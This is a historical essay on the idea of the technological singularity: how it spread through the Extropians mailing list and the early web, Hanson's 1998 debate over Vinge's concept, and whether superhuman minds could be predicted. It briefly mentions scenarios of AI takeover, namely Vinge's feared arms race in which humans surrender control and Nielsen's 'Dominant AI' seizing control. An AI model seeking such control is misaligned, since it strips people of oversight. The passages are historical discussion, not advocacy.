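In the 2003 annotations, Vinge wrote that planning might help in a soft takeoff lasting decades, but would be very hard in one that took a few hundred hours. The version he feared most was an arms race between two countries, each with its own "manhattan project" for superhuman power, in which the equivalent of decades of espionage is squeezed into the last few hours and people surrender all control. He thought rivalry made superhuman intelligence impossible to prevent, and in this scenario it also removes the chance to steer it.

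## How did the idea spread through mailing lists and the early web?

When Vinge presented his paper in March 1993, the extropians already had a magazine, an institute and an email list, though they had not set up any of these to discuss the singularity. The list gave the idea a regular audience willing to argue about it, while free copies of the paper on the web introduced it to readers who had never heard of the extropians. The paper's spread is fairly easy to trace, but the list's early history is harder because nobody has published its archive from before July 1996.

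### Who founded what, and when

The magazine *Extropy* came first. Max More and Tom Morrow, who signed their articles in the early issues with their original names, Max T. O'Connor and Tom W. Bell, printed fifty copies of the first issue in the fall of 1988, according to *The Subculture*, a later history of the movement. *The Subculture* also lists the physicist Richard Feynman as a subscriber, almost certainly a mistake, since he had died that February. The magazine had seventeen printed issues, the last in 1996, before More moved it to the web. According to Reboil's *Extropy*, a list of the magazine's contents, the second issue reviewed Moravec's *Mind Children*, so readers could learn about one of Vinge's main sources well before his essay was available.

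Writers disagree about when the institute began. More (1997), in *Extropy Institute*, gave 1992 and called the institute an outgrowth of the magazine. Vita-More (2006), in *ANNOUNCE*, the last president's notice that the institute was closing, gave 1990, as did Lifeboat Foundation's *The Principles of Extropy*. The magazine itself supports 1992. Its ninth issue carried an item headed "Extropy Institute (ExI) Launches", and its tenth reviewed *Nanosystems*, which Drexler published in 1992. Perhaps More and Bell were already using the name informally in 1990, but the accounts that give the earlier date all come from 2006 or later.

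Perry Metzger, a programmer, started the email list and "very soon turned it over", More wrote in August 1996. The institute usually dates the list's start to 1991. More was less sure in 1999, when he wrote "1991 or 1992", but he again pointed to 1991 in the institute's history in 2001. If the usual dates are right, the list is about a year older than the institute that came to own it.

### A private list with its own courts

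The list was private for its first five years. Freeman (1996), in *History/archive of list*, explained that subscribers needed a writer's permission to forward a post to anyone else. Another subscriber, Harvey Newstrom, recalled in a message that Yudkowsky quoted in 1999 that the list was for paying members only. More confirmed that one reason for the secrecy was to let people speak their minds without their employers hearing about it. Burch (1998), a lawyer and a director of the institute, added in *META* that most of the early participants knew one another off the list.

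The list also had what its 1996 welcome message called a "private legal code". The list administrator acted as judge, and an adjudicator heard appeals. Anyone who replied publicly to an insult, even to set the record straight, broke the rules too, and McFadzean warned that the administrator might censure or remove them. The arrangement let subscribers try out one of the movement's own ideas, since Bell had published an article called "Privately Produced Law" in *Extropy*.

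In *The Extropian Principles*, More (1996) told subscribers on July 25, 1996, that the list had moved to a new server under David McFadzean and that their posts were now appearing in a public archive. Burch later dated the change of software and server and the end of the subscription fee to "a little over three years" before August 1998, which would mean 1995. There may have been two moves, or he may have misremembered. The terms of membership are also unclear. More's notice of November 1997 called the list "members-only" but told readers how to join with a single email, and nine months later Burch described it as free.

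By then many subscribers were strangers to one another, and Burch announced new rules. Any subscriber could complain to the institute about a post, after first trying in good faith to settle the matter privately. The institute would then either expel the offender or do nothing. The loser could appeal to a panel of ordinary members, if the institute could find enough volunteers to form one. But the appeal gave members little protection, because the institute kept the right to remove anybody at any time without notice. The new rules left out the old warning against debating the basics.

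### How busy was it?

Tim May also posted heavily to the Extropians list. He was a founder of the Cypherpunks list, where programmers discussed how encryption could protect people's privacy from governments. In *Noise and the Nature of Mailing Lists*, May (1996) wrote that for most of 1993 the Extropians list had carried more messages per day than Cypherpunks. By late 1993 people were complaining about the noise. The list's managers tried letting subscribers rate posts and posters, and tried to limit how many posts each person could write. May thought these measures were well-intentioned but worse than the noise. He and Metzger had both left by early 1994.

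To explain why such cures fail, May compared a busy list to a crowded bar, where some of the talk is bad but something is always happening, and a quiet list to a nearly empty bar with a few drunks staring into their beers. Readers can filter out what they don't want from a busy list, but reviving a quiet one is much harder. By this reasoning, a quota is a mistake even when most posts are poor, because it could reduce the number of posts and make good ones less likely.

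One set of figures survives from the months after he left. The list's software sent out weekly statistics, and a subscriber forwarded one report to Cypherpunks with a joke about how quiet things had become without May. *Extropians List Statistics 5/23 (fwd)* (Wilson, 1994) records 24 messages from 21 addresses, with nobody posting more than twice. The heading covers twelve days, from May 23 to June 3, but the daily averages match only if the total is divided by seven, so the true rate was between two and about three and a half messages a day.

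Much later figures come from the public archive. Its index for August 2000, headed *Extropians*, gives a total of 1,633 messages.

| Period | Messages per day | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Most of 1993 | More than Cypherpunks; no figure | May's own memory, in 1996 |
| Late May and early June 1994 | 2 to 3.5 | The list's own statistics |
| January 1996 | Fewer than 1 | What May had heard from others |
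| August 2000 | About 53 | Total in the archive index |

The January 1996 figure is the least reliable, because May no longer subscribed, said that he was relying on "my sources", and expected current subscribers to correct him. If he was right, the list recovered quickly. In August 1996 a subscriber named Eugene Leitl was complaining about noise again, and More (1996) replied in *Extropians list archives (was transhuman sex)*. By the following March, More (1997) was writing in *Extropy Institute information* that the list "boils over with lively discussion", though he was advertising it.

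The quotas may have contributed to the collapse of 1994, but the departure of two very active writers would have cut the volume anyway (More later called Metzger "incredibly prolific"), and one short report is not enough to separate the two causes. The growth after 1996 is just as hard to explain, since the list dropped its fee and opened its archive while millions of people were getting email for the first time. The argument about quotas was still going in June 1999, when a post called *Improving the Extropians list* proposed a limit of three messages per person per day.

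### Who was reading?

In the spring of 1995, *Up, up and away*, an article in the *Ottawa Citizen* (McClellan, 1995), reported that the institute had about 360 paid members and that another 500 people followed the list. If the audience was about that size a year earlier, only a few percent of it posted during the week for which statistics survive. Most people who encountered the singularity on the list would have read about it without posting, and so left no record.

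Bostrom remembered four of the more thoughtful regular posters of the mid-1990s: Robin Hanson, the Swedish neuroscience student Anders Sandberg, Alexander "Sasha" Chislenko and Hal Finney. He thought the quality of posts on transhumanist lists varied greatly, "putting it mildly", but that the best were well ahead of anything in books or journals. He also said that many people first encountered transhumanist views through this list. As an insider he had reason to think well of it, but his praise is easier to believe because he also complained about the uneven quality.

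The Extropians list shared subscribers with the Cypherpunks list. Finney wrote about electronic cash for *Extropy*, and Russell Whitaker sent both lists an invitation to his party before the first extropian conference. Ideas could therefore pass between the lists through people who read both, even while the Extropians list's rules barred subscribers from forwarding posts.

### The essay that anyone could copy

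Vinge's essay first appeared in NASA's proceedings of the symposium, which few people outside aerospace would have seen. *Whole Earth Review*, a magazine that grew out of Stewart Brand's *Whole Earth Catalog*, brought it to a wider public in its winter 1993 issue. Electronic copies carried a notice that let anyone reproduce the entire article verbatim in any medium, provided they kept the notice attached.

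That permission probably did more to spread the essay than either printing. Anyone could put the text on a web page without writing to Vinge or a publisher, and several people did. Moravec had a copy on his pages, Sandberg had one among his transhumanist links, and Damien Sullivan kept one with other material on Vinge's work. Two of these hosts had ties to the extropians. Moravec had written two articles for *Extropy*, and Sandberg was one of the regulars Bostrom remembered. In the early 1990s, subscribers could therefore share the essay with anyone, but not the list's discussion of it.

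The notice protected whole copies from alteration, but people could still quote the essay selectively. Bostrom's history, for example, quotes only the two opening sentences, which contain the thirty-year forecast and the prediction that the human era will end. Someone who knew the essay only from such quotations would not know that its argument is conditional or that it discusses intelligence amplification at length.

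Some extropians met the idea through sources other than Vinge's essay. The book list at the end of the January 1996 version of More's *Extropian Principles* includes two of Vinge's stories but not the essay. The ten books that More recommended first include Stiegler's "The Gentle Seduction", a 1989 story in which technology changes too fast for people to keep up. The mailing list's welcome message recommended Drexler and Moravec but not Vinge. The Extropian FAQ, by Hibbert and colleagues, credited Vinge with popularizing the concept in *Marooned in Realtime*. They may have chosen a novel over a free essay because they were writing for people who might buy a book. Even so, the fiction seems to have been at least as well known among extropians as the essay.

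Some of the texts that introduced people to the Singularity defined it differently from Vinge. More's *Principles* described it as a time when everything would be so different, and changing so fast, that people could not accurately foresee life beyond it. The passage does not mention superhuman minds, and More attributed the expectation only to "some of us". The FAQ's first definition is even further from Vinge's. It begins with a feedback loop in which new technology supports more people, who then invent more technology. Physical limits must eventually slow this process, so the Singularity is the moment when progress is fastest. It is "singular" because it happens only once.

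The FAQ then gives Vinge's prediction horizon as an alternative, and adds that the horizon should recede as time passes. That is reasonable for horizons in general, but it does not fit the 1993 essay, which places the horizon at a particular event. If that event is coming, the horizon gets closer every year.

Readers of *Wired* got a version of the idea closer to the essay. The magazine's editor, Kevin Kelly, interviewed Vinge in 1995, and the Elon/Pew Predictions Database preserves the central passage. Vinge called his vision "very narrow" compared with other apocalyptic ideas. He kept to the argument about smarter machines, without giving a date or making any claim about exponential curves. But he said that things would be "completely unknowable" afterwards, a stronger claim than the one he made in 1998. Someone who knew Vinge only from the magazine could reasonably have thought he meant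 that nothing at all could be known about that future.

Damien Broderick, an Australian science fiction writer and critic, published the first popular book on the subject, *The Spike*, in 1997. He took the title from the shape of a graph that climbs until it is nearly vertical. The name emphasized speed, the part of the idea that Vinge would soon call a plausible side effect. In 2001 the inventor Ray Kurzweil republished Vinge's eight-year-old essay on his new website, KurzweilAI.net. The essay already had readers, since it had been free on other sites for much of that time, but the republication brought it a new audience.

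### Conferences, newsgroups and the press

The extropians also met in person. Their first conference, Extro 1, took place in Sunnyvale, California, on April 30 and May 1, 1994. The Lifeboat Foundation says the institute produced conferences from 1992, but the day before Extro 1 opened, Whitaker (1994) called it the first in *(Fwd) PARTY*. Marvin Minsky gave the keynote at Extro 2 in Santa Monica in June 1995, and Drexler gave it at Extro 3 in San Jose in August 1997. Both men had a part in the idea's early history, but the audiences were small, with 165 attendees at Extro 3.

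On Usenet, the natural meeting place was sci.nanotech, which the Extropian FAQ recommended to readers who wanted to know more about nanotechnology. Its moderator, J. Storrs Hall, also wrote six articles for *Extropy*. The singularity probably came up in the group, since nanotechnology enthusiasts were expecting an "assembler breakthrough" of their own. It is unknown how often it came up or how many of the group's readers went on to the Extropians list.

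Other mailing lists formed around the main one. By 1996 there was a separate Transhuman list, which Leitl thought unnecessary because there were too few good contributors to divide between lists. More replied that his own list had far fewer nasty fights, and that there was "zero chance" it would close to give the other a monopoly. The institute ran local lists for Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, the East Coast, Canada and Europe. Sweden's national transhumanist association began as a mailing list and only later became an organization, Sandberg recalled in 1999.

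Bostrom was posting to the Extropians list in October 1997, a few months before he co-founded the World Transhumanist Association, which later had discussion lists too. In April 1999, *Singularitarians policy* (Yudkowsky, 1999) described plans for another list, for people trying to bring about the singularity. Yudkowsky was considering posting a weekly summary of it to the Extropians list, which suggests that he still saw the older list as the place to reach everyone.

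Press coverage gave the extropians far more readers than they had subscribers, but it did not necessarily spread the idea of the singularity. *Wired* ran a long article, "Meet the Extropians", in October 1994. The following March, The Observer (1995) put them on the cover of its magazine section in Britain, and the *Ottawa Citizen* printed much the same article a week later. McClellan described the extropians' handshakes and new names, frozen brains, minds copied into computers, and More's proposal to privatize the air. The *Citizen* version never mentions the singularity or Vinge. McClellan evidently thought one man's plan to own several bodies made a better story than an argument about forecasting.

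### What survives

Deku-shrub, a LessWrong contributor, has collected most issues of *Extropy* from 1988 to 1996 and put them online. Only two of the roughly 175 titles in the contents list include the word "singularity". One is an interview, and the other is an article about wormholes in issue 11, from around 1993, which calls contact with other civilizations "A Post-Singularity Phase Change". The wormhole article's author evidently expected readers to know the word already, although a count of titles doesn't show how often the articles themselves discussed the idea.

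The list's public archive starts on July 25, 1996. Wei Dai, a programmer who took part in the discussions, later put a mirror of it on the web. An interactive explorer released in March 2026 first covered about 130,000 messages from some 2,000 authors over eight years. Its maker then added the list's successor, extropy-chat, bringing the total to about 256,000 messages over twenty years. Adrian Tymes, who had subscribed to both lists, pointed out the second archive and said it begins about a year and a half after Wei Dai's ends.

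The early posts are not publicly available, but in August 1996 More still had almost all of them on floppy disks. Hanson, who had "many megs" of his own, suggested that one volunteer collect everyone's files along with their permission to publish. A program could then delete all messages and quotations from people who had not agreed. More seconded the plan and asked for helpers, and two weeks later he asked who had volunteered.

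Nothing had come of it by June 1999, when Newstrom told Yudkowsky that the early days had not been archived. Yudkowsky replied, largely in capital letters, that people mourned the Library of Alexandria while this was going on "in our own backyard". More told him to relax, saying that he himself had practically everything and believed at least two other people did too. Freeman's 1996 description of the early posts as "essentially lost" was more accurate, because outsiders had little use for copies that nobody was allowed to publish.

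Some dates in the public archive are wrong. The index for August 2000 lists its earliest message as July 1996 and its latest as February 2036, probably because the archive software took dates from the clocks on subscribers' computers. Sorting the messages by date without correcting these errors will put some in the wrong year.

That index gives a rough measure of how prominent the singularity was. Of its few hundred subject lines, three contain the word or a form of it: "Singularity in Oz", "Burning Man 2000: Project Singularity" and a note to "singularitarianistically oriented persons". Five name Yudkowsky, several of them in a discussion of whether he should change his name. Other threads dealt with genetically modified rice, copyright, gun laws and whether tofu was safe. Subject lines are a poor guide to content, since discussions drift under the same heading, and a single month may not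 be typical. The count would surely have been higher in September 1998, when Hanson organized the exchange with Vinge. Still, this month's subject lines suggest a general discussion list on which the singularity was one interest among many, as does the cautious "some of us" in More's *Principles*.

Counting the word in every message, year by year, would be a much better measure. The explorer's keyword tags make this possible for the years since 1996, but not for 1993, when the essay was new and the list, by May's account, was at its busiest. Nobody can tell from public records who first told the list about the essay, whether subscribers had already worked through the argument from Vinge's novels, or which objections they raised before Hanson's commentators raised theirs. The gap misled Yudkowsky, who told Newstrom in 1999 that he had somehow got the impression that the list began in 1996.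 Historians who rely on the public archive can make a similar error and credit people who joined in 1996 with arguments that others may have made in private three years earlier.

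## Did the people discussing the singularity mean the same thing?

The Extropians list's private arguments of 1993 are unavailable, but a public one that Robin Hanson organized in September 1998 survives. He thought people had discussed the singularity in thousands of conversations without staying on any one claim long enough to examine it. His remedy, described in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (Hanson, 1998), was to have everyone discuss Vinge's version and have Vinge answer.

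### Who took part

Hanson invited 34 people, counting himself. They included Good, Drexler, Moravec, Minsky and Stent, who had all figured in the idea's early history. He also asked the physicists Freeman Dyson and Frank Tipler, the economists Hal Varian and Brad De Long, and Kevin Kelly of *Wired*. None of these ten wrote a comment.

Thirteen people took part in Hanson's discussion. Gregory Benford, David Brin and Damien Broderick wrote science fiction, Michael Nielsen was a quantum physicist, and Nick Bostrom was a philosopher. The others were Hanson, Max More, Anders Sandberg, Alexander Chislenko, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Peter McCluskey, Mitchell Porter and Damien Sullivan, most of them regulars on transhumanist lists. Given their backgrounds, it is not surprising that few doubted that people could build a machine as intelligent as a human. Vinge noticed the shortage of skeptics and argued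 their side himself, through an imagined essayist of 2050.

The thirteen comments, each limited to 1,500 words, were already on the web when Hanson announced the open discussion on August 17 in *Upcoming Vinge Singularity Discussion* (Hanson, 1998). Vinge's replies followed by early September, and the list then had two weeks, from September 6, to argue with all of them. Vinge and the commentators would receive every message with "singularity" in its subject line, according to *Vinge Discussion will be 9/6-19* (Hanson, 1998). Vinge warned that his answers might be slow or brief because a school term was under way.

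### Three meanings from Sandberg and three from Bostrom

Broderick's comment passed on a classification that Sandberg had made earlier. Sandberg had found three singularities in circulation:

- In the *transcension*, people become something more than human. Someone who uploads their mind and then redesigns it would be an example.
- The *inflexion point* is the moment when progress is fastest, after which it slows. The Extropian FAQ's first definition was of this kind.
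- The *prediction horizon*, or "wall", is the date beyond which forecasting fails, the sense that Vinge accepted as part of his own.

The inflexion point differs from the other meanings because it needs no superhuman mind and nothing has to become strange. Suppose there are 100 units of knowledge to discover, and the rate of discovery is proportional to the amount already known multiplied by the amount still unknown. With 10 units known, the rate is proportional to 10 × 90, or 900. It peaks at 2,500 when half is known, which is the inflexion point, and falls back to 900 when only 10 units remain. A singularity of this kind could pass without anybody noticing. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) cites one attempt to fit such curves to the history of physics, which put the midpoint, and therefore the singularity in physics, at 1925.

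Bostrom's comment separated three claims, all of which he thought Vinge believed. He called them Verticality (progress becomes extremely fast), Superintelligence and Unpredictability. He then asked what people should say if the first two came true and the third did not. They could say that there had been no singularity, or that there had been one and Vinge had been wrong about what it was like. Bostrom called this "a purely verbal question", but one worth settling so that people did not talk past each other.

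In his replies, Vinge left Verticality out of his definition, which settles part of the question. He found Unpredictability harder to give up and kept a weakened form of it.

### A horizon that moves

Chislenko had stopped believing in a single moment of change. He preferred the term "Concept Horizon", because a horizon depends on who is looking and has an "ever-elusive position". He wrote that the singularity had already arrived for most people, since they had no useful model of where civilization was going and more change would leave them about as confused as they already were.

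Mike Lorrey, a subscriber, took this further during the open discussion. He argued that people's intelligence would rise as they approached the singularity, letting them see further ahead, so it was "ALWAYS in the future" and nobody would ever reach it. He thought that some people alive in 1998 would already find the list's internet culture incomprehensible. Broderick replied sarcastically that such people used words like "geek" and "nerd", which are not terms of awe.

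A subscriber called den Otter objected that the arrival of superintelligence was a more useful definition, since it would be a real event at a fixed time, perhaps thirty years away. He added that Lorrey's savages and programmers belonged to the same species, whereas a superintelligence would be like an alien.

On September 19, Vinge gave his own reasons for preferring "singularity" to "horizon". He thought "horizon" suggested that the same person travels toward it and arrives. The coming change, he thought, might be as large as the change from a four-cell embryo to a child, and hardly anyone would describe a child as an improved embryo. He granted that "horizon" had the advantage of implying that change continues.

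The word "horizon" was also ambiguous by then. Sandberg meant a wall at a certain date, while Lorrey meant a limit that retreated. Yudkowsky used it in his comment for a period of up to a generation in which the first enhanced minds disrupt society, before self-improving machines take over.

### Had it already happened?

Sullivan proposed that the singularity had already happened. He wrote that no one person fully understands a Boeing 747, yet companies build them. Contracts, prices and writing let thousands of people combine into organizations that do what no single mind could, and the organizations dissolve when the work is finished. If superhuman accomplishment is the test, people have been living in the singularity for some time. Vinge recalled that an audience member at a 1982 AI conference had said that this version of the singularity happened centuries ago.

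Nielsen took Vinge to be predicting a "Dominant AI", a machine that seizes control wherever people care about being in charge. He thought this far from certain, since humans and bacteria both have a good claim to dominate the Earth but mostly need different things from it. Vinge liked the comparison and agreed that people and superhuman minds might coexist. A superhuman mind that left people alone would therefore meet Vinge's definition of the singularity but not Nielsen's.

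McCluskey wanted to replace the word "singularity" because he thought its mathematical overtones encouraged people with apocalyptic leanings to expect a sudden jump, when an S-shaped curve was more realistic. He suggested "the transcendence" or "the transcension". Broderick was already using "the Spike", and More predicted "a Surge, not a Singularity". New names would not have helped much, though, because Sandberg already used "transcension" for just one of the three meanings, and More's "Surge" was a rival forecast.

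### Vinge's two sentences and Hanson's surrender

Vinge opened his replies by saying that continued technical progress could plausibly produce superhuman intelligence, and that progress would then be qualitatively harder to understand. He repeated this definition in his answer to Broderick and again on the list.

Hanson first responded on September 7 that he could hardly object to the softer wording, "qualitatively less understandable", and that timing was now the central issue. He wrote that most thoughtful people would agree that their descendants might become unimaginable over a billion years. But Vinge seemed to expect this within a few years of the first superhuman machines, and Hanson wanted to see the analysis behind that. He could find only an analogy between faster thinking and faster evolution, so he asked the other subscribers how they would translate it.

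The participants preferred to discuss their own versions of the singularity. By September 11, Hanson was complaining that the conversation kept breaking up into lists of possibilities. He said he would leave Bostrom's scenario aside, because Vinge had disavowed it, and that he should probably stop answering Yudkowsky too. He offered to discuss other people's singularities in a few weeks.

Yudkowsky did not see the problem. He thought Vinge's idea was correct but too abstract to test, so somebody had to supply a specific model with assumptions that people could challenge. He offered one based on a seed AI, a program that improves its own design. Hanson answered that the model's assumptions were too unusual to represent what Vinge probably meant. He had asked about Vinge's concept to avoid an "elephant that becomes all things to all people". If Vinge could not or would not defend his claims,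 Hanson would settle for a consensus that Vinge had not supported them.

Yudkowsky replied that Vinge was "_busy_" and argued that an author need not defend every point in person if a supporter can do it. He also thought Hanson had mistaken the subject by treating the singularity as a concept in Vinge's mind. Yudkowsky was asking about "*Earth's* Singularity," and he regarded the singularity as something that happens to civilizations, which Vinge had noticed but not invented.

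Yudkowsky was right that the future does not depend on what Vinge meant. But his approach makes his position hard to criticize. In the same message he said that his description of a seed AI would be irrelevant if the singularity came through improved human brains instead, so someone could refute his model completely without changing his confidence in the singularity. He expected that any serious flaw in his version would probably appear in the others too, but he did not show this.

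Vinge's next message reached the list on September 16. He repeated his two points and added that they did not specify or restrict what the world would be like afterwards. He also denied having written off Bostrom's scenario, though he allowed that Hanson might understand what he had said better than he did himself. He then ranked the possibilities by likelihood, which he called "really foolish". He thought the most likely was a very fast transition through networks of many small computers, and the second most likely was no singularity at all, because people would never learn to manage complex software.

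Hanson replied 33 minutes later with "O.K. Uncle," an American schoolyard phrase for surrender. He had wrongly assumed that Vinge's concept was specific enough to keep a discussion focused. Vinge seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans". Vinge also had dramatic opinions about when and how fast those changes would come, but they were not part of the concept, and Hanson thought Vinge was unwilling to defend them.

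Hanson's criticism was a little unfair. Vinge had given a reason for expecting speed, even if it was only an analogy, and his second point was about the kind of change as well as its size. But Hanson had found a real weakness. In 1993 Vinge had predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, which anyone could check in 2023. In 1998 he more carefully called such intelligence "a plausible eventuality" if progress continues for "another few years", a claim that no date could prove wrong.

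### Everyone's own singularity

Two days after Hanson's surrender, Yudkowsky posted a parody in the style of the King James Bible. In it, men of different professions encounter the singularity, and each sees it "as if he himself had invented it". Vinge, the mathematician, sees models breaking down. Drexler sees complete control over matter. Hanson finds that it violates the laws of economics and must therefore proceed at a reasonable pace. Science fiction authors, who have watched the government ruin the space program, expect only a few people to get in and everyone else to obstruct them. Yudkowsky included himself as a "cognitive engineer" who loves intelligence and therefore exalts the singularity above all else.

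The joke about the authors fits Benford closely, since he had predicted that most of humanity would be left out and resent it. More had made the joke's point seriously in his comment. He thought computer scientists found it easier than economists to believe that superintelligence would remake everything overnight.

The parody also suggests why the word spread so easily. An economist, a novelist and a physicist could each find a question from their own field in it, and someone who rejected one part could still be interested in the rest. Good's "intelligence explosion" was much more specific, and academics had largely ignored it since 1965. That comparison is only suggestive, because Vinge's novels, the web and an active mailing list also helped spread his term.

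The confusion continued into the 2000s. In July 2001 Harvey Newstrom asked the list whether anyone else remembered an earlier, more generic meaning of "singularity" or whether he was misremembering. Sandberg joked that Newstrom came from a parallel universe. On his transhumanist web page, Sandberg wrote that the term had no clear definition, and in a 2009 survey he counted nine meanings, including a crisis caused by growing complexity and infinite progress, which he thought hardly anyone believed in. He added that the word had led some people to dismiss the subject as physically impossible.

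Hanson failed to get others to examine one argument at length, but Bostrom's distinctions proved useful. Sandberg credited Bostrom's 1998 comment with first identifying the three main groups of meanings. Yudkowsky changed his position. In 1998 he had told Hanson that his own idea of the singularity was recognizably an instance of Vinge's. In his 2007 essay on the three schools, he put Vinge in one school and himself in another, and argued that the strong forms of the schools' claims tend to contradict each other. He also complained about people who mashed the schools together into "Singularity paste".

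Bostrom eventually dropped the word "singularity". In *Superintelligence*, he wrote that people had used it "confusedly in many disparate senses", and chose "intelligence explosion" and "superintelligence" instead (Bostrom, 2014). By then, *A critical discussion of Vinge's singularity concept* (Brin, Broderick and colleagues, 2013) had reprinted eight of the thirteen comments, but not McCluskey's proposal to rename the singularity, in an anthology that More co-edited.

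Whether the singularity has happened depends on the definition. By Sullivan's definition it happened long ago, and by Lorrey's it never will. If it is an inflexion point, it may have passed in 1925 for physics. Vinge expected his version between 2005 and 2030. In his comment, Porter had suggested that people list the assumptions on which their scenarios differed and make each one an axis of a large table. Bostrom's three claims alone would give eight cells, and people could then argue about a cell without agreeing on what to call it. Vinge liked the idea and thought almost every cell would have science fiction stories in it.

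## Can we predict anything about a world with superhuman minds?

Vinge's claim that nobody could foresee a world with superhuman minds drew the most criticism from Hanson's commentators. He supported it mostly with comparisons to animals and some speculation about minds that can merge and divide, but he never set it out as a formal argument.

### The opaque wall and the fast dog

In his *Omni* column, Vinge had complained that science fiction writers could no longer extrapolate to an interstellar future. In the 1993 essay, he wrote that they felt "an opaque wall across the future", and that even an empire within the solar system was now behind that wall. He had also heard comic book writers worry about how to draw anything spectacular once ordinary technology could produce any visible effect.

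People manage well enough with colleagues who are cleverer than they are. Vinge's explanation of why a superhuman mind would be different depends on his distinction between weak and strong superhumanity. A weakly superhuman mind is a human-like mind that runs faster. At a million times human speed, it would do about 38,000 years of thinking in two weeks, and Vinge expected it to burn out within a few weeks. It would be formidable, but its thoughts would be the kinds that people have, so someone with enough time could follow them.

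To explain the strong kind, Vinge used the example of a dog whose mind runs much faster than normal. He asked whether a thousand years of a dog's life would "add up to any human insight". At a million times normal speed, those years would pass in less than nine hours, but the dog would presumably still lack human insight. Vinge allowed that cleverly rewiring the dog's mind first might change the result. A strongly superhuman mind would differ from a human one roughly as a human mind differs from a dog's, so extra time would not help a person catch up. He admitted that it was hard to describe such a mind precisely.

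The example shows that speed alone does not produce understanding. It doesn't show that there can be minds as far beyond human minds as human minds are beyond those of dogs. Vinge assumed that there can, and much of the argument in 1998 was about this assumption.

Vinge's most specific suggestion about strong superhumanity was that it could become hard to tell where one mind stopped and the next began. Human minds are separate and exchange information slowly, through speech and writing, but minds on a fast network could exchange it at almost any rate. Vinge asked what happens "when pieces of ego can be copied and merged", and when a self can grow or shrink to fit the problem it is working on. If a mind copied itself, the copy promised somebody a favor, and the two then merged with a third mind, it would be unclear who owed the favor. Vinge thought that ordinary ideas of good and evil would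 fit such a world badly because they assume isolated minds that don't change much. He still expected some kind of ethics to survive, perhaps with rules that used the bandwidth between two minds to decide whether they counted as one.

Vinge took this further in a short essay for a British science fiction convention in 1996, which he attached to his replies two years later. Bacteria of very different types swap genes, so a losing strain's solution to a problem can survive in the winning strains. Companies do something similar, since a failed firm's knowledge usually ends up elsewhere, and few people die when a firm fails. Vinge imagined a network with billions of nodes, many of them superhuman. They might join into one very large mind to work on a hard problem and later break up into smaller ones, some "perhaps of merely human size". He introduced the essay as one "possible flavor of unknowability"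 and added a "[sic]" and a smiley, joking about the fact that he had called the post-human era in a sense beyond human knowing and then described it in some detail.

### How strong was the claim?

Vinge's wording varied considerably. In his 1983 *Omni* column, he wrote that the world would pass "far beyond our understanding", supporting this with little more than a comparison to a black hole. His 1993 essay is longer and in places more modest. He wrote of what would happen a month or two after the singularity, "I have only analogies to point to", and gave the rise of humankind as the analogy.

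In *Singular Visionary*, a *Wired* interview (Kelly, 1995), Vinge made his strongest claim about predicting a world with superhuman minds, saying that things are "completely unknowable beyond that point". Later in the interview, he did make a guess about what lies beyond it while discussing Fermi's paradox, the puzzle of why people see no sign of other civilizations if intelligent life is common. One explanation is that civilizations become so weird that nobody can interact with them. Vinge had come to take this explanation seriously because he could see humanity "becoming weird".

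Kelly also asked Vinge what the change would be like for a person who lived through it. Vinge said that someone whose mind grew a million or a billion times larger would resemble their old self about as much as an adult resembles a fertilized egg. Kelly objected that this sounded like birth. Vinge agreed, but said that it was still the end of Kevin Kelly. He compared a person's essence to a thimble of indigo dye. The dye would turn a bathtub blue and might leave a trace in a swimming pool, but the change would eventually be like pouring the thimble into the Atlantic.

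"Unknowable" can mean several things here, as chess shows. Someone playing against Deep Blue cannot predict its next move. But they know it is trying to win, and can safely predict that it will beat an amateur. They also know some of its limits, since a bishop must stay on squares of one color however well Deep Blue plays. A weak player who knows all this still has no idea how a board looks to a grandmaster.

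Vinge's comparisons with animals are most convincing as reasons why a superhuman mind's actions, and what its world would feel like, would be hard to predict. His speculation about merging selves makes goals harder to predict too, because a forecast based on goals assumes a fairly stable agent that holds them. Neither idea has much bearing on the limits such a mind would face.

### Are people like goldfish?

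Hanson thought the animal comparison failed. Goldfish don't understand people, he wrote, mainly because they seem incapable of understanding anything abstract, whereas people have general language and can reason about things they have never met. Theories of language and computation distinguish sharply between general systems and very restricted ones, and humans are already general. He pointed to how much researchers had learned about quantum computers after only a few years of serious thought. He added that humanity is not limited to what one brain can understand, because groups understand things that none of their members do.

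He had been making this argument on the Extropians list since July. Hanson (1998), in *Incomprehensible Minds*, argued that psychology, neuroscience and AI research already supply concepts for imagining "a zoo of possible minds", and that people could work out which of these minds somebody would want to build and which would compete well. Vinge is right only if the world starts producing minds that these concepts cannot describe before it has got very far with those they can, and if the indescribable minds are the important ones. Hanson expected foresight to fade gradually, as it always has, but he admitted that he had been "seduced by the apparent generality" of human language and computation.

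Hanson's argument better supports the claim that people could understand a world with superhuman minds than the claim that they could predict it. Isaac Newton could presumably have learned from a teacher how a transistor works, but he could hardly have predicted one in 1700. Hanson also saw no reason why people could not develop any missing concepts themselves. Perhaps they could, but it might take them fifty years, and the superhuman minds might act before then.

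Vinge replied that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson. His intuition still favored the strong claim, but over the previous five or ten years he had found a view like Hanson's more and more plausible. He imagined a superhuman whose self-aware part was no deeper than a human being, supported by a vast unconscious organization that sorted and compared information. The idea drew on Minsky's *Society of Mind*, which treats a mind as a collection of simpler agents. Such a creature might seem to itself like a person with extraordinarily good intuition.

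Damien Sullivan noticed that large companies already work somewhat like this. Their chief executives are ordinary people whose decisions draw on more information processing than anyone could do alone. An outsider may understand an executive's ambitions and still be unable to predict what the company will announce next week. If Vinge's picture is right, people might likewise understand a superhuman's goals without being able to predict its actions.

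Sullivan's main argument came from the theory of computation. A universal computer can run any program, given enough time and memory. The Church–Turing thesis holds that such a machine can carry out any procedure that a person could carry out by following definite rules. People can follow a program's steps with pencil and paper, so in this sense they are universal too. Sullivan concluded that a superhuman mind would differ from a human one only as a Pentium differs from an older chip. He could see a difference in kind only between a computer and something like a wristwatch. In a message that Hanson quoted, he also accused believers in incomprehensible machines of incoherence. They relied on the Church–Turing thesis to argue that a computer could match the mind, he said, and then supposed that the result would do something no computer can.

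Sullivan granted that some ideas might need more memory than a human mind has. This is a large concession, and time is just as serious a problem. A person doing one step per second would need about 32 million years to reproduce one second's work by a computer that performs a million billion steps per second. And like the man in Searle's Chinese room, the person could run a superhuman's program correctly and never understand why it worked.

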